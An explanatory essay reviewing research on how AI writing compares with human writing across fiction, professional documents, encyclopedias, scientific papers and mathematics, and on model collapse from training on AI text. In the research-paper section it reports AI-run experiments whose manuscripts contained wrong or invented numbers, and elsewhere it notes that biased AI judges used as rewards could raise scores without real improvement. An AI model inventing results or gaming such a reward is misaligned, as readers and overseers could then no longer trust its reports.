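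Predictability is one measurable form of this. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) took short stories from the *New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers, and stopped each one partway through. A language model then wrote the next sentence, and Sui compared it with the author's. Sui used the model's own next-word probabilities to measure how surprising each sentence was.

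Across 28 models, the human authors' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the models' sentences. In one example, the author introduced a twist that created tension, while the model filled the gap with a stock line of dialogue.

A model's own sentences will naturally be more predictable to it than anyone else's, which could explain the gap. To allow for this, Sui added a second measure, which subtracts how likely each word would be without the earlier part of the story, and checked the results using a separate model. The gap remained. It was larger for the *New Yorker* stories than for the workshop ones, and larger for fiction than for practical writing.

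More surprising text also tended to score higher for quality, though Sui found signs of diminishing returns at the extremes. This suggests that the best fiction is much less predictable than AI's but still far from random.

General readers may not share this taste. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected readers' ratings of 200 short stories, half by people and half by AI. Readers tended to give lower ratings to stories with more unpredictable wording, though the relationship was weak. The human stories came from an online collection of responses to writing prompts, not from the *New Yorker*. An unexpected sentence is more likely to be deliberate in a carefully edited story than in amateur fiction, where it may often be a mistake.

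So ordinary readers may reward AI for the same quality that experts mark down. Sui also found that models trained to follow instructions or to reason at length were further from the human authors than the base models they started from. This makes sense, because a user who asks a factual question wants the expected answer, which a novelist often needs to avoid.

None of the 28 models was a leading commercial system, so the gap may be larger or smaller for the best models. But if training for reliability causes the gap, more capable models will not automatically close it.

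### The effect of an AI label

Readers of published books usually have a belief about who wrote them, which blind tests leave out. Readers consistently rate text lower when they believe an AI wrote it. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which labeling a story as AI-written lowered its ratings, whether an AI or a person had written it.

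A poetry study from the same year separated the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Smithsonian magazine reported that scientists told a third of the participants that a chatbot had written the poems, told another third that people had, and told the rest nothing. All three groups read poems by both. Participants gave higher ratings when they were told that people had written the poems, whether or not that was true. Those who were told nothing preferred the chatbot's poems on average.

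*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) measured the bias by having people and AI models judge literary passages under true and false authorship labels. Labelling a passage as human-written shifted people's choices towards it by 13.7 percentage points and AI models' choices by 34.3. The models presumably learned this bias from text that people wrote.

In the Villanova study, the penalty was too small to cancel readers' preference for AI text. Readers rated a story about 3% higher when they believed a person had written it, but they rated the AI stories 6% higher than the human ones. If the two effects add together, a correctly labeled AI story would still have rated about 3% above a correctly labeled human story.

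*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which the bias against AI writing appeared very difficult to overcome. But the bias may affect what people say about a story more than what they do. *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants said they preferred human stories, yet most spent as much time and money on a story labeled as AI-written as on one labeled as human-written.

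That behaviour matters for publishing because AI text is so cheap. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that even readers who mildly prefer human books might buy an AI book at a much lower price. Their experiment couldn't test this because none of the judges knew which passages came from AI.

Some readers may also value human authorship for reasons other than the quality of the text. Weisberg argues that people write to express themselves and make sense of their lives, and that a better story from a machine would not replace that. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the expert writers after telling them that they had chosen AI passages over human ones. Many lost confidence in their own judgement, and some came to see the value of writing in the process and the intention behind it. This view is reasonable, but the writers adopted it only after they had preferred AI passages by their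 original criteria.

### Can readers tell?

Without a label, readers are poor at recognising AI fiction. In two further Villanova experiments, 905 people each read a pair of stories on the same theme and tried to pick the human one. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other.

The 40% is odd, because guessing would be right half the time. If the readers were divided fairly evenly between the two experiments, chance would almost never produce a figure that low. The readers probably noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. In The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), Weisberg suggests that people underestimate AI because they assume good fiction requires emotional understanding and lived experience. Someone who believes that will naturally credit the better story to the person.

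Experience with AI helped readers choose correctly, but experience with fiction did not. AI stories probably share patterns that a reader can't recognize from a single story.

### AI judges of AI stories

Developers and researchers often use language models instead of human judges to rate stories. If this worked, fiction would have an automatic score too.

Tutone and colleagues tested the idea by having a model rate their 200 stories on the same 11 qualities as the human readers, without telling it who wrote them. The human readers saw little difference between the AI and human stories. They rated the AI stories clearly higher only for authenticity and for elaboration, which mostly reflects the amount of detail. On creativity, the AI stories averaged 3.27 out of 5 and the human stories 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

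The judge model rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. It gave every one of them full marks for creativity, originality and several other qualities, although five different models had written them. Its scores on those qualities therefore don't distinguish good AI stories from mediocre ones.

It was not much better with the human stories. Its scores for surprise had almost no relation to the readers' scores, with a correlation of 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its scores for elaboration had the highest correlation with the readers' scores, at only 0.31.

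AI judges thus favour the style of AI text when they don't know its source, but mark a passage down heavily when it is labelled as AI-written. These opposite biases make their scores easy to shift without changing the quality of the writing. A laboratory that used such a judge as the reward in reinforcement learning would probably get longer, more detailed stories in the style that models already favour. Scores would rise, but readers might notice no improvement.

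### The same story many times

All these comparisons judge texts one at a time or in pairs, so they don't measure repetition across many texts. If a model ends nearly every story with a quiet reconciliation in a kitchen, each story might well beat a human one when its reader hasn't seen the others. But someone who read twelve of them in one issue of a magazine would tire of the ending.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024) compared stories people wrote alone with stories by people who could ask an AI for one story idea or for up to five. Readers found the stories by writers who could get five ideas more enjoyable, better written and less boring than those written alone, though no funnier. But the stories that drew on AI were more similar to one another. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, but people who read many of the stories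 got less variety.

Part of the cause lies in how developers train models on people's preferences. Raters tend to favour familiar patterns, and earlier research that Sui cites found that training on their choices pushes a model towards a small set of safe outputs. Companies also serve the same few models to millions of users, so one model's habits can appear in far more stories than any single author could write. (Training on AI text can reduce variety further, but this sameness doesn't depend on it.)

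Fine-tuning may offer a partial remedy. Thirty models, each trained on a different author, should write in different styles, and the detectors used by Chakrabarty and colleagues rarely flagged their output as AI-written. But human authors had already invented those styles. Each fine-tuned model also contributed only one passage, so the experiment couldn't show whether passages from the same model would be much alike.

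Single comparisons probably overstate how much readers would enjoy reading AI fiction regularly. Participants in the Villanova study each read only one or two stories, too few to grow tired of AI fiction. A better test would give one group a different AI story every week for several months, give another group human stories, and compare how many people in each group wanted to continue.

### Why prizes don't settle the question

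Literary prizes seem to solve several of these problems, because their judges are experts who read complete stories and choose from a large field. A win for an AI story would therefore be much stronger evidence than a 54% preference for short passages, but only if everyone knows who wrote the winner.

In 2026 people disputed whether AI had written entries to the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The organisers cleared the entries, so their success is not evidence that AI can win such a prize. Treating it as evidence because some readers found the style suspicious would be unfair to the writers.

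Suspicion about style is especially weak evidence of AI use now that readers often mistake AI stories for human ones, and presumably make the opposite mistake too. Passing a detector that misses 97% of passages from fine-tuned models doesn't prove that a writer worked alone, and a text that looks like AI might come from a person who writes in a conventional style. Yet Marketplace notes that authors have lost publishing deals, or had their books withdrawn from sale, after people accused them of using AI.

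Someone could also secretly submit an AI story and win, and if nobody suspected it, the win would count as a human success. Even if they confessed, it would be unclear how much the AI had contributed, because they may have supplied the idea, picked the best of fifty drafts and rewritten the ending. Prize organizers who wanted to measure AI's ability would need a separate entry category, with a record of every instruction and edit.

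### Short passages and old models

The best evidence concerns passages of at most 450 words, while a novel may have 100,000. Short passages suit AI because they don't need a coherent plot or a character who changes over time. FlowingData (2026) made this point about the *New York Times* quiz and guessed that human writers would do better at longer texts for now. Research that Sui cites supports this guess. It found that models have difficulty sustaining suspense and keeping a long story coherent.

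Chakrabarty and colleagues calculate that a fine-tuned model could produce 100,000 words for $25 to $276, compared with $25,000 at the rate they paid their writers. They stress that this covers only raw text. Someone would still have to plan the book, divide it into pieces the model can handle, and edit the results into a whole, so a novel made that way would be partly human work.

Tests of whole novels are rare, partly because reading takes so long. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours. If each of the 516 general readers had read one human novel and one AI novel, the reading alone would have taken almost 7,000 hours and cost about $100,000 at the study's rate of $15 an hour. That is expensive for an academic experiment, but an AI company could easily afford it.

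Researchers have studied essays even less. Nearly all the comparisons use fiction or poetry, and none had readers judge a complete essay. An essay has to make an argument as well as read smoothly, so careful readers might stop preferring clear AI prose once they check the reasoning or the facts.

The experts who strongly preferred human writing to prompted AI were also judging models from 2024, which several newer generations have since replaced. University of Florida researchers found ChatGPT's stories slightly weaker than human ones that year, but AI stories were ahead in the more recent Villanova study. The two studies used different stories and readers, so they don't measure a trend, but they are a reason not to assume the experts' preference is permanent.

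Newer models may not write better fiction, however. Much recent training has focused on reasoning and verifiable tasks, and Sui found that models trained to reason wrote less like professional writers than their base versions did. So Lambert could be right that AI writing has mostly levelled off, even while AI programming improves quickly. Repeating the 50-author experiment with current models, using prompting alone, would test this directly. If trained writers still strongly preferred the human passages after more than two years of rapid progress elsewhere, that would be good evidence that broad capability can lag far behind narrow capability.

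## How does AI do at reference, professional and scholarly writing?

A story succeeds if it has the intended effect on its readers, but a legal memo or an encyclopedia article also has to be accurate, complete and useful. General readers like smooth prose, which helps AI in fiction, but their preference is a poor guide to the quality of reference and professional writing because an invented statistic reads as smoothly as a real one.

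Researchers mainly measure the quality of such writing by having experts compare texts blind, or by splitting a text into factual claims and checking each one against a source. Experts can judge usefulness and structure, but may miss an error they don't look up. Checking claims catches errors but not omissions, so an article about a drug could pass every check and still leave out its most dangerous side effect.

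Both methods usually produce an average, which can hide how serious the errors are. Suppose a person and an AI each write an article about a medicine, and each article makes 100 claims. The person's article has six trivial errors, such as a wrong founding date for the manufacturer. The AI's article has two errors, a misspelt name and a dose ten times too high. The AI's article scores 98% for accuracy and the person's 94%, even though the AI's dosage error could kill somebody.

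### Professional documents

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on work that professionals produce for a living, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours.

Other experts in the same occupation see the request and rank two or more unlabelled documents. For a public set of 220 tasks, each model answered every task three times, and three experts graded each answer. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

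In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated its work as good as the human document or better in 47.6% of comparisons and preferred the human document in the other 52.4%. Because ties count in the AI's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50% if there were any ties.

The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not followed the instructions. GPT-5 followed instructions better and made few factual errors. It lost mainly on formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling it to check its own work removed the squares and, with other fixes, raised its win rate by five percentage points. So part of the professionals' early lead came from faults that were easy to correct.

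GDPval scores have since risen a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that model, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts preferred the human document to GPT-5.5's in only about 15% of comparisons. Some caution is warranted because OpenAI both runs the test and competes in it, although its first results ranked a rival's model highest. OpenAI's newer models may do better still, but EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that the company had published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra.

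The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, so a single verdict is fairly noisy, but the average over hundreds of tasks is much less noisy.

A more serious limitation is that the request contains everything the model needs. Real clients often don't know exactly what they want, and finding out is part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context.

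A win rate also leaves out how much damage the losses do. Suppose a firm has AI write 100 reports. In 85 cases the AI's report is worth $100 more than a person's would have been, in 14 it is worth $100 less, and in one it contains a mistake that costs $20,000. AI wins 85% of the comparisons, but the firm ends up $12,900 worse off.

The models look far weaker on harder work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested them in fields such as law, finance, biology and chip design, and the best scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month. Kan and colleagues also criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy rather than by where advanced AI would be most valuable. Much of GDPx is not writing, so the 12% doesn't contradict GDPval's 85%, but it fits Epoch AI's finding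 that recent models fell short of its standard for an employee. AI now seems better than a typical professional at producing a well-specified document, but much less dependable when the work is difficult or the request is vague.

### Encyclopedia articles

The largest public experiment with AI-written reference articles is probably Grokipedia, which Elon Musk launched in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. It began with 885,279 articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that about 56% of the articles collected for the study carried Wikipedia's licence, and that these were on average 90% similar to the Wikipedia versions. Much of any comparison between the two encyclopedias is therefore between Wikipedia's text and near-copies of it.

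The other articles are more informative but cite worse sources. They were 3.2 times as likely as Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite one they have blacklisted. Grokipedia as a whole cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

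Length could explain some of this. Grokipedia's articles are much longer than Wikipedia's and cite about twice as many sources, so they have more chances to include an unreliable one. But if the sources were as good as Wikipedia's, doubling their number could at most double the chance that an article includes an unreliable one, and Grokipedia's articles are 3.2 times as likely to include one. Grokipedia also has a lower share of reliable sources, which length can't explain.

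Wikipedia's editors avoid sources they distrust, so judging Grokipedia by their standards may be unfair for some borderline sources, but not for Stormfront. Grokipedia cites more academic and government sources than Wikipedia, which relies more on news websites.

None of these figures measures accuracy, because a true statement can have a bad source, and a respectable source may not support the sentence that cites it. To find out which encyclopedia makes fewer mistakes, experts would have to check a random sample of claims from both and count serious errors separately. A longer article can also have a lower error rate but more errors. For example, an article with 300 claims and a 3% error rate contains nine errors, while one with 100 claims and a 5% error rate contains five.

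There is somewhat more evidence on political slant. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which both encyclopedias' framing mostly leaned left, but Grokipedia's was modestly and consistently to the right of Wikipedia's. The two earlier studies of slant covered only 6 and 395 pairs of articles. Wikipedia is not a neutral standard, since researchers have found bias in many of its articles on American politics and have blamed the narrow range of people who edit it.

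Grokipedia is one product, and its owner chose how it would work. Its weak sourcing shows that a company can publish hundreds of thousands of fluent articles without making them dependable. We can't infer much from it about what a current model could do with strict rules on sources and a careful human editor.

### Research papers

AI can now produce a whole scientific paper. According to its developers, a system called AI Scientist-v2 came up with hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote a manuscript that scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a leading AI conference (*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, 2026). But workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, and one success doesn't show how often such a system fails.

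*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gives a better idea of the usual standard. An automated reviewer assessed papers by four AI systems, along with human papers that ICLR had accepted or rejected in 2025.

| Papers | Number | Share the AI reviewer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR | 100 | 76% |
| Human, rejected by ICLR | 100 | 52% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 41% |
| FARS | 102 | 22% |
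| Codex | 39 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 5% |

The reviewer was lenient, since it accepted more than half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, but it accepted a smaller share of each AI system's papers. With only 39 papers, the gap between the acceptance rates for Claude Code's papers and the rejected human papers could be due to chance, but the gap between Claude Code's papers and the accepted human papers is too large to be chance.

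AI judges of fiction favour AI stories, and a similar bias in AI reviewers of papers would make these results too generous. There is some evidence against such a bias from *AiraXiv* (2026), a publishing platform for papers by people and AI, where AI reviewers gave AI-generated submissions lower average scores than human ones. Given one paper that human experts had accepted and one they had rejected, the AI reviewers would also score the accepted paper higher about 78% of the time.

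*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) concludes that a language model reviewing a finance paper can tell whether it is correct and clearly written, "but not whether it matters". AI reviewers are also easy to deceive. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a test in which they accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers.

More worryingly, a paper can look sound when the research behind it is not. The same paper describes an evaluation by Beel and colleagues in which 5 of 12 AI-run experiments failed, and 4 of the 7 resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. In another test, auditors tried to detect hidden flaws in the methods of AI-written research. They were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, barely better than guessing, but 81.5% of the time when they also had records of how the AI did the work.

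Peer reviewers normally see only the manuscript. This was tolerable when writing a convincing paper took so much effort that few people would do it without real results. It works less well now that writing one takes very little effort, and journals could reasonably start to require the research records as well.

Nobody knows exactly how much of the scientific literature AI has written, because many authors don't disclose their use of it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science* cites large-scale evidence that journals' policies have not led to reliable disclosure, so researchers rely on detection software. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that software flagged at least one passage as AI-written in about a quarter of economics working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research and in nearly half of those on the public preprint site arXiv. In 2022 the share was almost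 zero. A flagged passage may be only a paragraph that AI polished, so these figures don't measure how much of the research AI did.

The journal *Organization Science* received 42% more submissions after ChatGPT came out, and its editors attribute nearly all of the increase to heavily AI-written manuscripts. More than 30% of its referee reports show some use of AI. The editors warn that this encourages more research rather than better research.

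### Can a correct text fail to give understanding?

A paper can be correct even when its readers, or its own authors, can't explain why the result holds. Mathematicians have argued about this more than anyone, because AI now solves major open problems in their field. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In this declaration, they argued that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

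Famous problems used to be so hard that solving one almost always produced new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that large numbers of AI solutions, announced in a rush and without a proper write-up, will interrupt this process. People also learn by working on problems, including ones they fail to solve.

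In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that even people who only need answers from mathematics should care about understanding it, because without understanding they can't work out which answers they need. For example, an engineer who asks the wrong question gets a theorem that is correct but useless to them.

Other mathematicians disagreed, though they also value understanding. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, objected to ranking it above solving problems, because many good mathematicians, Gowers included, care most about the problems and see understanding as a means to solve them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians have long relied on theorems they haven't fully understood. The proof of one famous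 classification theorem is thousands of pages long, too much for any one person to absorb fully. But somebody understood each part of that proof when they wrote it, which may not be true of a proof by AI.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response to AI. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. For the 2027 conference, each author may appear on at most five submissions, and every paper is public and names its authors. The *Call for Papers* also requires all authors to be human and to disclose any substantial use of AI.

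Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the work. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the video, but allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions. STOC lists 1,665 for 2027, despite a limit of five per author. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The video rule should deter people who can't explain their papers at all, but an author could rehearse a script written by AI, and reviewers could mistake nervousness for ignorance. The committee calls its rules experiments and won't announce its decisions until February 2027.

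The video tests whether the authors understand the paper. AI could also help readers learn from it. M. Levent Doğan, in the second of the two responses, questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay limited in other ways. A model that can find a proof might also write a clear introduction to it, work through examples and answer a confused student's questions at any hour. If so, AI could repair much of the damage that the medallists fear, although it couldn't replace what people learn from struggling with a problem themselves.

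GDPval and the studies of Grokipedia and peer review didn't test this possibility, because their judges graded documents, examined citations or scored papers rather than measuring what readers learned. Asking readers how much they learned wouldn't be enough, because an explanation that is easy to follow can make people think they understand more than they do. The programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how AI affected their speed, and readers may be no better at judging what they have learned. A fair test would randomly assign students a human or an AI explanation of the same proof, then ask them a week later to solve new problems that depend on the proof's main idea.

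## What happens when AI is trained on text written by AI?

Language models now write some of the text that later models learn from. People publish what a model produces, and developers collect it with the rest of the web to train the next model. Developers also use models to generate training data. A new model can therefore pick up an older model's strengths and faults. This feedback loop is separate from the one in which AI does AI research, and could counteract that one if each generation of models learned from worse text than the last.

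### An experiment over nine generations

The best-known warning comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then cut the articles into short blocks and had the model continue each one. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process for nine generations.

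The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. The first model scored 34. Later models scored 20 to 28 points worse when the researchers kept none of the original articles in the training data, but only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10% of the originals each time.

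The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with some muddled sentences about architecture. Given the same passage, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models wrote more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Their output became both less varied and less accurate, which the researchers called model collapse.

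### A bell curve that shrinks

A much simpler process shows how variety disappears. Suppose sentence lengths in human writing follow a bell curve. We draw 100 lengths from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 more from the new curve, and keep going. Each new curve stands for a model trained only on the output of the one before.

The width of a bell curve is usually measured by its variance, the average squared distance from the centre. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, calculates this distance from the sample's own average. A sample is always a little closer to its own average than to the true centre, so the estimate tends to be too small. With n samples, its expected value is (n − 1)/n of the true variance, as Turgeman and Tirer (2026) note in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance shrinks by 1%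 each generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Yet *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still falls to zero in every run. The average stays constant because, at any given time, a few runs have a very large variance. The same happens to gamblers who win or lose half their money in each round with equal probability. Their average wealth never changes, but a win and a loss leave a gambler with 75% of the original stake, so almost everybody ends up with next to nothing.

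### Why unusual text disappears first

Narrowing a bell curve affects its edges far more than its middle. If the variance fell to 37% of its original value and the centre stayed in place, the share of sentences more than one original standard deviation from the centre would fall from 32% to about 10%. The share more than three original standard deviations away would fall from about one in 370 to less than one in a million.

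*RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of someone rolling a die ten times without getting a 2, which happens about 16% of the time. If they then reweight the die to match those ten rolls, it can never land on 2 again. Words can disappear in the same way. A word that appears once in a collection of text has about a 37% chance of being absent from a new collection of the same size drawn at random from the same word frequencies. For a word that appears ten times, the chance is about one in 22,000.

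Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text. Common words would therefore survive for a very long time, even if no human text were ever used again. Real models may lose unusual wording faster, because developers often set them to favour likely words. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found in experiments that error rose faster when the models generated more predictable text.

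In writing, the rare material includes obscure facts, minority dialects and strange plot turns. A model could lose much of this and still write fluently, with little change in its average score. The loss would matter most in fiction, where the best human authors are already much less predictable than AI.

### What if developers keep the human text?

The bell-curve process throws away all the human samples after the first generation, which developers have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared that approach with a more realistic one. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, then had each model write a new set of stories. In one version, the new stories replaced the old ones, and the models' error rose with each generation. In the other, the new stories joined the old ones, and the error stayed the same or fell. (The original stories were themselves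 the work of older OpenAI models, so this experiment tested the value of keeping the original text, not of human authorship.)

They also proved a similar result for a simple statistical model. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If new data join the old, the error after n generations is multiplied by:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

If each new batch of AI-written data is added to the earlier data, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so its mistakes add only 1/n² of the original squared error. The total error therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original. After 100 generations it is about 1.6 times the original, compared with 100 times if each model trains only on a same-sized batch written by the previous model. A larger amount of purely AI-written data does not give the same protection. If the newest model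 wrote all the data, and the amount grew just as quickly, the error would be about 5.2 times the original after 100 generations and would keep rising.

Rare details can disappear even when the average error is limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a similar test on images of faces, the models trained on accumulated images still generated faces of both men and women but seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories.

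Researchers disagree partly about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one earlier experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this a collapse because the error had risen, while others said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues seem right both to argue that the most alarming predictions depend on developers deleting old data and to take the loss of rare content seriously.

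### What if nobody can tell which text is human?

Turgeman and Tirer studied a bell-curve model in which every new batch mixes human and AI samples, nobody knows which is which, and all the old data are kept. They proved that the fitted curve still approaches the true one if human samples make up any fixed share of each batch, even 1%. If the process starts with 100 human samples, the expected variance is never more than 2% too small. But the curve approaches the true one more slowly once AI supplies more than half of each batch, and this can be extremely slow when the AI share is very high.

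*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) has a less comforting result. In another simple model, even a small share of low-quality AI data limits how much a system can learn, no matter how much more data it gets. The two results differ because they assume different kinds of error. Turgeman and Tirer's AI samples contain chance errors, which fresh human data can gradually correct. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the AI data are wrong in the same way every time. For example, if 10% of texts overstate the length of a river by 100 kilometres and the rest are right, the average will be 10 kilometres too long, however many texts there are.

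AI writing has both kinds of fault, and its habits of style are closer to the second. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) looked at webpages published since ChatGPT came out and found that em dashes are about twice as frequent as in 2023, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as frequent. Collecting more text from the same web wouldn't dilute those habits.

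### AI text that makes training better

Developers add AI text to training data on purpose because it can help. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web pages and AI text. With large training sets, models trained on one-third web pages reworded by AI and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same accuracy at predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web pages alone. Training on reworded pages alone brought no such gain.

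The results were worse for textbooks that AI wrote from scratch. Models trained only on these textbooks did notably worse than models trained on web pages. The textbooks helped when they made up a third of a large training set, but did harm when they made up two-thirds.

This pattern makes sense if the useful information comes from people. A reworded page takes its facts from a human document and presents them more clearly, while a textbook written from scratch can contain only what the AI has already learned. But the comparison may overstate the advantage of rewording, because Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages, which are easy to improve.

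In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared AI text with carefully selected web pages instead and still found a benefit. They had models turn web pages into tables, tutorials, mathematics problems, and questions with answers. Adding this material to ordinary pages improved benchmark scores whether it made up 10% or 90% of the mixture, and helped most at 60% to 80%. A model with one billion weights usually rewrote pages about as well as one with 27 billion, which also suggests that the gain came from the format rather than the rewriter's knowledge.

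Variety in the training text mattered more than neatness. All of 1,000 mathematics problems written by Alibaba's Qwen3 followed the instructions, but 115 began with identical text. Another model, SmolLM2, gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, but its most common opening appeared only three times. Models trained on SmolLM2's messier, more varied text did better than those trained on Qwen3's. Qwen3 and SmolLM2 differ in other ways too, but a broader comparison also linked uniform text to worse results.

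Neither study gives much reason to expect better prose. The tests covered next-word prediction, facts, reading and reasoning, and nobody judged the models' stories or essays. Both studies also covered only one generation of models trained on AI text, so they couldn't show whether the benefits would continue or small losses would build up in later generations.

### The check supplies the new information

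A model can also learn from its own output if something outside the model selects the good parts. Suppose a model is correct in about 10% of its attempts at a set of 1,000 mathematics problems, and its developers have the correct answers.

1. The model makes 100 attempts at each problem, or 100,000 in total.
2. A program compares the answers and keeps the correct attempts, about 10,000 of them.
3. The developers train the model on those attempts, which makes it more likely to reason in ways that worked.
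4. The improved model tries again, and can now solve some problems that it always got wrong before.

The model wrote all of this new training data, but the information about which attempts were right came from the answer key. If the developers had kept all 100,000 attempts, the model would mostly have learned to repeat its mistakes.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small image model on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then on its own pictures for 40 rounds. Without a check, the digits degraded badly. When an outside checker removed the poor pictures, the model's digits became about as sharp as those from a model trained on 60,000 real pictures. The extra knowledge of what digits look like must have come from the checker.

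The checker also limits how far the system can improve. Yi and colleagues proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated rounds of filtering and training move a system towards the checker's own estimate. The system improves quickly at first because filtering removes many chance errors. But if the checker is slightly wrong, progress stalls and can reverse as the system keeps learning the checker's mistakes.

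Developers can check quotations and facts in prose against sources, but they have no comparable check for whether a story is moving or an idea is worth having. An AI judge that gives every AI story full marks for creativity, as one did in Tutone and colleagues' study, would add no information because it would reject nothing. Ordinary readers would add some, but repeatedly selecting the outputs they prefer would move the model towards prose that is easy to follow. Such selection can prevent one kind of decline while causing another. Earlier research that Yi and colleagues cite found that always keeping the outputs people prefer eventually destroys variety.

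People already do some checking when they publish AI text. Someone who asks for five drafts, posts the best one and corrects its errors adds human judgement, which is missing when a website posts thousands of articles nobody has read. Developers who collect both kinds of page would benefit from telling them apart, perhaps more than from separating human text from AI text.

### How much published text does AI write?

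Bestvater and colleagues estimate that 10% of English-language pages across the web showed significant signs of AI authorship in July 2026. Their sample came from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers often use for training. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. About 10% of .com pages from 2026 showed signs of AI, compared with about 1% of pages on American university and government sites.

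These figures include pages that a person wrote and AI then edited substantially. The 35% is also less certain than the 10%, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages may not be typical. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all by mistake, but an error rate that low hardly affects an estimate of 10%.

The Pew Research Center, where Bestvater and Smith work, also checked some of the pages with a second detector, which agreed with the first 96% of the time. Two detectors that each flagged a random 5% of pages would agree about 90% of the time, so 96% is less impressive than it sounds. The detectors are much better at estimating an overall share than at judging a single page.

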